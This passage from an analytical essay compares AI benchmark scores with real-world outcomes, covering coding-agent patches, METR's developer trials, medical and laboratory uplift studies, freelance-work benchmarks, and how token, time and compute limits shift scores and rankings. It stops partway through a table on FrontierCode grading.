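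Better prompting may well fix problems with style and conventions, but other faults look harder to remove automatically. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 6,724 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified and found 2,717 edits in them that the fix didn't need. In a simulated clean-up, a program undid edits whenever the agent's own tests still passed without them. It removed 70% of the unneeded edits, but more than 40% of what it removed was needed, and about one patch in eight then failed the benchmark. Another 23% of the unneeded edits stayed in because the agent's tests depended on them.

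So a score of 66% on SWE-bench Verified didn't mean that a model could close two-thirds of a project's issues unaided. The study is much less informative about how useful the models were to developers willing to fix their patches, because a rejected patch can still save work.

### The forerunner: how long a repair takes

In a small study published in August, METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's own researchers then reviewed 15 of the model's patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

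None of the 15 solutions was acceptable, but 11 of them had also failed the tests. The relevant result is that none of the four that passed was acceptable, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 50%. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. The later study did not count inadequate tests as a fault.

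METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four patches that passed, about a third of the time the original work took. These estimates are rough, and METR's staff made them by comparing each patch with the human solution, which a developer doing the work for the first time wouldn't have. If they are roughly right, a patch that can't be merged as written could still save considerable time, as long as checking it doesn't take longer than the time saved. METR did this work partly to understand why experienced developers in its own trial took longer when they used AI.

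The two studies can't be read as a trend because the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average in the first study and about 17 in the second.

### Has the gap narrowed since?

The models in METR's study are now old. In Vals AI's results, Claude Opus 5 passes 98% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that take a person under 15 minutes and 97% of those that take up to an hour. Vals AI has archived the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI argued against using it for frontier models, citing contamination and faulty tests (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

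Even when a model's test score is near-perfect, the gap between that score and the share of its patches maintainers would accept could be large or small. If maintainers still accepted about 55% of passing patches, after adjustment, a model that scored 97% would have a gap of over 40 points. If they accepted its passing patches as readily as human ones, the gap would be close to zero. Nobody seems to have published the acceptance rate for 2026 models. METR's *Notes*, where the original study appeared, had no repeat of it by mid-November 2026, and there is no sign of a direct replication by another group with those models.

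Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, expects such gaps to close quickly. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he reasons that if capabilities double every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall doesn't last long. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon based on maintainers' judgments would climb from 8 minutes to 50 in roughly 8 to 16 months. The time horizon based on tests would rise too over that period, so the models could become far more useful without the two standards agreeing any better.

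Several newer benchmarks are designed to grade code by maintainers' standards. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements from real code reviews into tests that run alongside the usual ones. Many of the AI fixes that passed the usual tests broke these requirements, which supports METR's finding without relying on four people's judgement. Snorkel AI (2026) reports a "basic" solve rate for working code and a separate "tasteful" rate that also counts quality. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a Cognition benchmark with the same aim. None of these benchmarks repeats METR's blind review, so their scores can't show whether the 24-point gap has changed.

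One maintainer's account suggests that AI patches have improved. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests it receives now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year AI fixes went from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right. This is an experienced maintainer's impression of a single project, and people had usually chosen which fixes to submit.

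The evidence about what happens after a merge is firmer. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same popular projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. For example, if 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents wrote about 70% of the fixes to their own changes, which spared people much of the extra repair work, although somebody still had to notice the faults and review the fixes.

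Acceptance by a maintainer is an imperfect standard. Outside a blind study, it depends partly on who submits the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that in five projects, 61% of human pull requests that no third party had approved were merged, compared with 12% of those from agents. The same study re-examined 30 merged agent fixes meant to make software faster. Nine either gave no significant speedup on the main workload or slowed it down, and nearly half of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs their tests did not cover.

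## Do high scores predict results when people use AI?

The maintainers in METR's study judged code that models had written alone. People using AI at work usually describe the problem, read the output, keep some of it and redo the rest. Researchers test whether people do better this way than without AI by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks.

Results can fall short of a benchmark score for three broad reasons: the work may differ from the benchmark's tasks, people may not get the model to perform as well as it can, or whoever receives the work may demand more than the grader did. Most studies don't separate these reasons, but a medical trial came close to isolating the effect of how people use the model by giving the same cases to the models alone and to people using them.

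### Medical advice, with and without a person in between

By 2025 the leading language models had near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams. That year, Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford published *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, which tested whether members of the public could benefit from the models' medical knowledge. The 1,298 participants judged cases drawn from ten medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source it liked.

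The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when working from the scenarios on their own, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group.

Choosing the right course of action was harder for the models themselves. They chose correctly 56.3% of the time alone, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, again no better than the control group. Exam scores were a poor guide to performance on this task even before users were involved, and accuracy was only about 12 points lower when people used the models.

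The conversations help explain the loss. Users often left out details that mattered, whereas a model tested alone was given the whole scenario. The models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. The researchers also tried replacing the participants with patients simulated by a language model, which is much cheaper than recruiting people, but the simulations didn't predict where real people would fail.

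The participants were acting out a scenario, so they may have taken less care than a worried patient would. The models are also old, and one that asked better questions might close some of the 60-point gap. We can't tell from exam scores whether newer models do this, because an exam question already contains the facts needed to answer it.

### Novices in a laboratory

Results on biology benchmarks had raised the worry that a novice using AI might be able to do laboratory work that normally takes years of training. For example, in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

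*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome, set in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

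Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

The trial had only nine successes in all, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The models of mid-2025 most likely helped a little, but an improvement as large as the virology scores might have suggested looks unlikely.

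The benchmark and the trial differ in at least two ways. The benchmark tests written answers, while the trial involved eight weeks of hands-on laboratory work. The trial's participants were also novices, who can use an expert-level answer only if they know what to ask and can act on the reply. The trial can't show how much each difference mattered, because a model can't do the laboratory work alone. The participants' opinions are suggestive, though. The AI group's belief that the models had helped fell between week two and week eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

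### Experts slowed down by AI

Novices have a lot to gain from a knowledgeable assistant, but METR studied experienced developers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, each taking about two hours, and the researchers randomly chose, with roughly even odds, whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

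Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 issues in METR's maintainer study, which suggests that it could do a good deal of this kind of work alone. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI, but after the study they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

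The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but it is hard to reconcile with a large average time saving in this setting. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six. The other ten were unclear.

All three kinds of gap are present here. The projects were large and mature, averaging over a million lines of code, so the work was messier than most benchmark tasks. The developers had to prompt the model, wait for it and check its output. Their time also included revisions after another developer reviewed the change, so they had to meet the project's standards, not just pass a set of tests.

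A trial also accounts for what the person could have done unaided, which a benchmark leaves out. A model that solves half of a project's issues could greatly help a newcomer but slow down someone who has known the code for five years, even though its benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

### Why the follow-up is hard to read

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. This time AI seemed to help. With AI, returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

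METR doesn't trust these numbers because by then many developers disliked working without AI so much that they wouldn't join a study that took it away on half their tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to join. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer wrote of avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

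Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, five would take 90 minutes each and the other five would take 40, an average saving of 35%. If the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI helps least, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%, even if those tasks are assigned at random, because randomisation can't correct for tasks left out of the study.

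Some of the tasks that did enter the study had problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't say how long the original task had taken. Some did work of different quality with AI than without it, for example by writing more or less documentation.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true benefit, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. Both conclusions seem reasonable, but the data provide little information about the size of the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a 2026 reanalysis, estimated speedups from about 5% to 25% for different mixes of tasks and developers, compared with roughly 6% for the experiment overall. Its author deliberately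 leaned towards high values to see how large a speedup selection might be hiding, so the top of that range isn't a best guess.

Asking developers directly whether AI helps them would avoid the selection problem, but people in the original trial were wrong about whether it had. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout.

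### Two measures of paid work

Trials with people are slow, so the models tested are out of date by the time a trial ends. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 instead compare models with human professionals on work that people are paid to do, and their results differ greatly.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and other experts produced or reviewed the material. One task asks a supervisor at a private investigation firm to compile a report on an insurance claim. For the main results, experts in the same occupation compared AI and human work on 220 of the tasks without being told which was which, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. They rated the work of the best model,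 Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 past projects bought from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project includes the brief, the input files and the version a professional delivered. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and pass it only if a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

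The February 2026 scores in the table come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison written for Epoch AI.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Written by professionals | Past projects, mostly freelance |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
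| What counts as success | Experts prefer the AI's work or call it a tie | A client would accept it, and it is as good as the human version |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

### Why 74% and 4%?

The freelance projects take about four times as long, which Brand and Burnham give as part of the explanation, but later results count against this. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared models' success rates on short and long projects. Success rates did not fall on projects that take people longer, and if anything they rose slightly. The models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes.

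The kind of work is a better explanation. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index leans towards work that people judge by looking or listening, and models have been much weaker at that. It leans this way partly because it left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. GDPval also excludes some tasks, including those that depend on talking to other people or on proprietary software.

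Another reason, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, is that GDPval spells out each task in detail, whereas freelance briefs are vague. This has some support, since models did worse on GDPval when OpenAI's researchers gave them less context. But the Remote Labor Index team checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the job, and removed projects that required talking to the client. Brand and Burnham conclude that both benchmarks give the model everything it needs. Vague briefs therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap.

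The two benchmarks also differ in what they accept as success, though less than the names of their measures suggest, because both count a tie with the professional as a success. GDPval graders judge which piece of work is better, so their judgments don't show whether the AI's report was usable or whether an employer would have sent it out unchanged. On the Remote Labor Index, one missing file or an amateurish render can cause an otherwise good project to fail. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

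They also report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. But with a pass rate of 2.5%, chance alone would produce about 95% agreement (0.975² + 0.025²), so the figure doesn't show that evaluators agreed about which projects deserved to pass.

The test setup also held the models back on the Remote Labor Index. According to Brand and Burnham, early runs had a one-hour limit for projects that take people days, and the computers had little of the relevant software. The benchmark's makers later allowed more time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. The setup therefore can't have been the main reason for the gap in February.

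### From 4% to 41% in nine months

Scores on the Remote Labor Index were low at first but rose during 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, about ten times the best score in February. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the 41.3% figure from Anthropic's own comparisons, which put Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

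The July increase came from both better models and another round of improvements to the setup. The Center gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. It also added a separate critic agent that reviewed work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Because both the models and the setup changed, the results don't show how much each contributed. Earlier models might have done better than 4% under the July conditions.

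This benchmark was too pessimistic. Anyone who took the 2.5% as a measure of how far AI was from doing freelance work would have been badly wrong within about a year. A better indicator was available from the start. Evaluators also judged which of two AI versions came closer to completing a project, and their answers produced an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. That score was already rising steadily while almost every project still failed, because it reflected improvements too small to produce a finished project.

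The 41.3% is still a benchmark score, since no client paid for the work and the evaluators played the client's part. It also doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of freelance work, because the projects cover about a third of Upwork's categories and involve no conversation with the customer. In GDPval, OpenAI's researchers estimate that experts could save time and money by trying a model, checking the result and redoing the work themselves where necessary. They calculated this from assumed workflows and didn't observe anyone working this way.

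### Two-thirds of the marks, but not up to the job

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% on the tasks' rubrics.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round in November, none of the six models met the standard that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The tasks were real and the models worked alone, so the difference between 65% and a failure comes from the standard of acceptance, not from artificial tasks or clumsy users. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the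 work is done. An article with most of the right content and one serious mistake can earn most of the marks, but an editor would still have to fix it before publication.

Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, and Epoch AI's staff set the standard for their own jobs. The result is still useful to weigh against the Remote Labor Index, where a model released the same month produced acceptable work on two in five projects.

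### Where benchmarks were a good guide

Benchmarks have predicted results best when the work resembled a benchmark. Before METR's trial, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server that had to pass a set of tests they could see. Becker and colleagues note that developers with AI were 56% faster, and another experiment with artificial coding tasks found a speedup of 21%. The tasks were self-contained, work counted as finished when it passed the tests, and the models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. These conditions largely removed all three sources of trouble, and models that were good at coding tests made people faster.

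Studies of developers doing their ordinary jobs have also found that output rose, by 14% to 51%. They are weaker evidence because they measured output by counts such as lines of code and pull requests. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or by leading people to split their work into smaller pieces.

Benchmark scores and real-world results have also moved in the same direction. Scores rose throughout 2025, and the developers who returned for METR's follow-up went from a probable slowdown to a probable speedup. Their greater experience with the tools may explain some of that change, and METR's selection problems make its size uncertain.

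Benchmark scores have been much less helpful for predicting how large the difference between models will be. In November, Hinchcliffe reports, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 174 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-6 Astra about 169, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch's index ranked them in the same order as the Remote Labor Index did, but a buyer could not have inferred from a five-point lead that one model would complete twice as many freelance projects as the other.

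## How do limits on tokens and running time change a score?

Almost every benchmark sets some limit on a run, because a model can produce text for a very long time and that text costs money. Benchmarks usually limit tokens for models that answer questions, and may also limit time, steps, money or computer memory for agents. Early runs of the Remote Labor Index, for example, had a one-hour limit.

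### What happens at the token limit

A token limit is the largest number of tokens a model may produce before the software running it stops the output. Most current models produce written reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning usually counts towards the limit. The model normally has no information about the limit. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the limit never enters the prompt and that giving a model its budget takes a separate mechanism. If the output breaks off during the reasoning, there is usually no answer to grade, and the grader records a failure just as it would for a wrong answer.

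*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 8.4% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K with thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens. Thinking used all the tokens, so the average answer was zero tokens long. With thinking off and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same model scored 93%.

A score under a limit therefore measures being correct and finishing in time:

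score = (share of tasks the model gets right with no limit) × (share of those right answers that finish within the limit)

In an invented example, model A would solve 80% of the tasks without a token or time limit, but 30% of its correct answers run past the limit. Model B would solve 65% and loses only 5% of its correct answers. With the limit, A scores 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%, and B scores 0.65 × 0.95, or about 62%. The limit turns A's 15-point lead into a deficit of almost 6 points. To match B, A would have to finish about 77% of its correct answers in time. Someone who sees only the scores with the limit can't tell that A would solve more of the tasks without it.

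### What happens when evaluators raise the limit

Verma also tested Qwen3-8B at several token limits with thinking off. A 256-token limit cut off 59% of the answers, and the model scored 52%. A 512-token limit cut off 3%, and the model scored 92%. In a separate comparison on 512 problems, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens made 197 wrong answers correct and no correct answers wrong.

Raising the limit further, from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, changed 7 of 1,319 final answers. One change made a right answer wrong, and none made a wrong answer right. The average output grew only from 290 tokens to 293, because a model that has finished its answer doesn't use the remaining tokens. A generous limit therefore adds little computation on a task like this, except in the occasional very long run.

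A limit that is high enough for one model can be too low for another. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) were looking for signs of contamination in five open models when they noticed that their limit of 320 tokens had cut off many answers. They reran the same 200 GSM8K problems with a limit of 768 tokens.

| Model | Answers cut off at 320 | Score at 320 | Rank | Score at 768 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
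| Phi-3-mini | 11.3% | 82.0% | 1 | 87.5% | 2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3% | 72.0% | 2 | 86.5% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 71.0% | 3 | 93.0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.7% | 47.5% | 4= | 69.5% | 4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 14.5% | 47.5% | 4= | 48.5% | 5 |

The shares of answers cut off also cover reworded versions of the problems. In the reruns, Qwen2.5-7B went from third to first, and two models that had tied ended up 21 points apart. SmolLM2 gained only one point, so it would have got most of its unfinished problems wrong anyway. A large share of cut-off answers is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure the points lost. The reruns also used a more flexible program for finding the answer in the text, which may account for part of the Qwen models' gains, but no model gained more points than it could have lost to the limit.

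These limits are very small by current standards. Gao and colleagues had each model attempt 100 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench five times, with a limit of 128,000 tokens per attempt. Over 500 attempts each, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna never reached the limit, Claude Fable 5 reached it three times, and Qwen3.8-27B reached it 150 times.

The team ran that model with a limit of 250,000 tokens and then cut the saved outputs back to 128,000, so both scores come from the same runs. The model scored 66.8% at the lower limit and 70.0% at the higher one. Of the 150 runs interrupted at the lower limit, 124 also hit the higher one, which limited the gain from the extra tokens. Eight runs became unstable and used all 250,000 tokens without producing any code. One of these repeated the same phrase 7,743 times, and failing a run like that seems fair at any limit.

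Many of the interrupted runs contained a complete solution, which the model kept rechecking until it reached the limit. The harness could often recover that solution, and only 35 of the 500 runs ended with no code. A harness that accepted only finished answers would have given the same runs a lower score.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models on three benchmarks at seven token limits, from 64 to 4,096. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B 62% to 49% at a limit of 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS led 95% to 78% at 4,096. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps that large on 1,319 problems.

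The leader also changed on the other two benchmarks, but those changes are less convincing. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.3 70B was clearly ahead at the middle limits, but GPT-OSS's lead of less than four points at 4,096 tokens was not statistically significant. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, came first at 512 tokens with 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The ranking at that limit depends more on which model finishes its answers than on which one knows more science.

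Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the models on only the questions that all four had finished, to separate knowledge from speed. On MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS came first on the full set, but Qwen-3 32B came first on the questions all four had finished. They consider it equally legitimate to measure whether a model can answer "given enough tokens" and whether it can answer "within the budget". However, the results on the finished questions are only a rough guide to what the models could do without a limit, because those questions are probably easier than the rest.

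The same study reports that models sometimes lost a correct answer when they had more tokens, which it attributes to overthinking. This is doubtful. The prompts didn't mention the limit, and the models always picked the most likely next token, so an answer that finishes within a low limit should come out the same at a higher one. Yet in 1,193 cases a model finished at both limits and went from right to wrong. Small variations between runs, or between the companies hosting the models, are a likelier cause. (Raising a model's reasoning effort is different, because it does change how the model thinks, and it can lower some scores.)

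Limits can also be set relative to each model's normal output. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens four models normally used on mathematics problems, then allowed them only a fraction of that number. With 30% of their usual tokens, Grok 4.1 still scored 80–90%, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 7% and 47%, depending on how they had to reason. With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek scored 17% when it reasoned first and 53% when it had to answer directly. Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads a model, but a simpler explanation is that many runs ended before they reached an answer.

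### Time, steps and computing power for agents

Agents can also run out of time. Terminal-Bench gives them tasks that they complete by typing commands into a computer, and earlier versions set a separate time limit for each task. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 timed out. The share ranged from 18% with one harness to 68% with another, though the harnesses ran different sets of models.

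To test whether attempts that ran out of time would have failed anyway, Buchanan and colleagues gave some agents up to 32 times as long. At the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2, a simpler one that came with the benchmark. With the extra time, the gap nearly closed. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex mostly let the model solve tasks faster, but anyone comparing only the original scores would have thought it let the model solve harder ones. Several small open models levelled off well below the leading models even with more time.

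Terminal-Bench's task contributors based the original limits on their own resource use, and some limits were too tight even for the reference solution. Version 4.0 simplified this by allowing eight hours for every task, and frontier models now rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did, and it also struggled to stay within its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

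The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource allowances and kept everything else the same. The most generous setup scored 6 percentage points higher than the least generous, according to learn-anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a copy of the company's post. According to a summary by ZenML, a software company, extra resources up to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious failures, such as crashes from brief spikes in memory use. Beyond that, they helped agents solve tasks they would otherwise have failed. The extra resources therefore correct the score up to that point and then start to make the test easier. Anthropic also warned against reading much into leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points, according to gu-log's *Anthropic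 Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026).

Limits on the number of steps can have larger effects. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents in three-dimensional scenes, compared limits from 10 to 150 steps. As the limit increased, overall scores rose by 12 to 28 points, depending on the agent, and the agents' ranking changed. Scores on camera tasks rose by 51 points on average, but scores on tasks with articulated objects barely changed.

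The widest comparison of token budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. The budgets below count all the tokens a model reads and writes during an attempt.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
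|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains mean different things on different benchmarks. On HealthBench, 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference, so the usual limit isn't limiting these models' scores. On Terminal-Bench, the budget rose by only about a third and all six models were still improving when they reached the new limit, so a larger increase might have added much more.

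The large gains also need careful interpretation. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. Models could also submit many answers, and a run succeeded if any was right, so a bigger budget allowed more guesses. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A user who needs one answer and can't check it would benefit less from a bigger budget.

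Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. A benchmark that keeps the same small budget for years can therefore miss some of the progress between model generations.

### Users have limits too

There is still a good reason to set limits, which is that real use has them too. A customer won't wait an hour for an answer, and a company won't pay $50 to settle a $20 complaint. If model A takes too long to finish its correct answers, its users will notice, but a benchmark with no time limit won't show this weakness.

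Some benchmarks make the limit part of the task. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests the building of conversational agents for businesses and caps an agent's average spending per conversation. The easy budget covers a frontier model such as Claude Opus 5, while the hard one requires a much cheaper model such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Without a budget, a developer could avoid most of the engineering problem by giving the company's policy and tools to the strongest model available. *TML-Bench* (2026) gives data-science agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes because it treats producing a quick first version and improving it step by step as different abilities.

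A limit is justified when it resembles the one users face, but a token limit often doesn't. In the programming tests by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote about ten times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Terra and scored 88% to Terra's 81%. Each cost about $3.40 per 100 problems, because DeepSeek's tokens are much cheaper. A tight token limit could have reversed their order without saving a buyer any money.

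A limit on each output is also different from a limit on the whole task. The same study ran Qwen3.8-27B in a harness that divides a problem into a series of fresh calls, each with its own 128,000 tokens. The model's score rose from 66.8% to 92.4%, and its total output was two and a half times as large. Only 5.6 points of the gain came from problems where the single call had produced no code, so the harness did more than avoid the limit. It also planned the work and ran the public tests where it could.

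Hidden limits are harsher than most real deadlines. Someone who knows they have ten minutes left will write down their best answer, but a model that can't see its limit may still be checking a correct answer when the output stops.

### Plotting the score against the budget

Evaluators don't have to choose between a tight limit and a generous one. They can report the score at every budget up to some maximum. McFadyen and colleagues do this by recording how many tokens each run had used when it first produced its best-scoring answer. On a benchmark graded pass or fail, the score at budget *t* is

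S(*t*) = (number of runs with a correct answer within *t* tokens) / (total number of runs)

One set of long runs is enough to draw the whole curve. In the invented example, B leads A by 62% to 56% at the original limit. As the limit rises, B levels off at 65%, while A overtakes it and ends at 80%. A buyer who needs quick answers can compare the models at a limit that suits them and choose B, while someone who wants to know the most the models can do can compare them at the highest limit and choose A. If one curve were higher throughout, the choice of limit wouldn't affect the ranking.

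Scores at both high and low limits matter for safety testing. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores at high limits indicate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and those at low limits indicate what people with few resources could do.

A graph of score against budget can measure the budget in tokens, minutes or dollars, and models may rank differently on each. For a buyer, dollars or minutes are usually more useful than tokens. A curve that is still rising at the largest budget gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

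Reading a whole curve from long runs has two problems. First, cutting a long run short shows how a model performs when it hasn't been told about the limit. A model told it had ten minutes might work differently, so evaluators who want to measure how well it meets a deadline have to tell it the deadline and run the test again. Second, a curve based on the best answer so far can never fall, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores dropped on most of the benchmarks.

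Because long runs are expensive, many evaluators will still publish a score at a single limit. Verma recommends choosing that limit on a separate set of tasks, by raising it until almost no answers are cut off and the score stops improving. The published result should include the limit, the typical and longest output lengths, the rule for stopping, and the share of answers that reached the limit. That share would at least have given readers reason to doubt Qwen2.5-7B's 71%.

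## Who sets the pass mark, and how much depends on where it lies?

An answer can finish within its token and time limits and still fail, because somebody has decided how good it must be. That decision is trivial for a multiple-choice question, but for code, reports or designs it involves a long series of judgements, most of which the final score doesn't show. FrontierCode, Cognition's test of whether maintainers would merge a model's code, is a useful example because Cognition has described its rules in some detail.

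### How FrontierCode grades a patch

The first version, released in June 2026, has 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers built them from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria, and Lu and colleagues describe six ways to check them.

| Method | What happens | The patch passes when |
|---|---|---|
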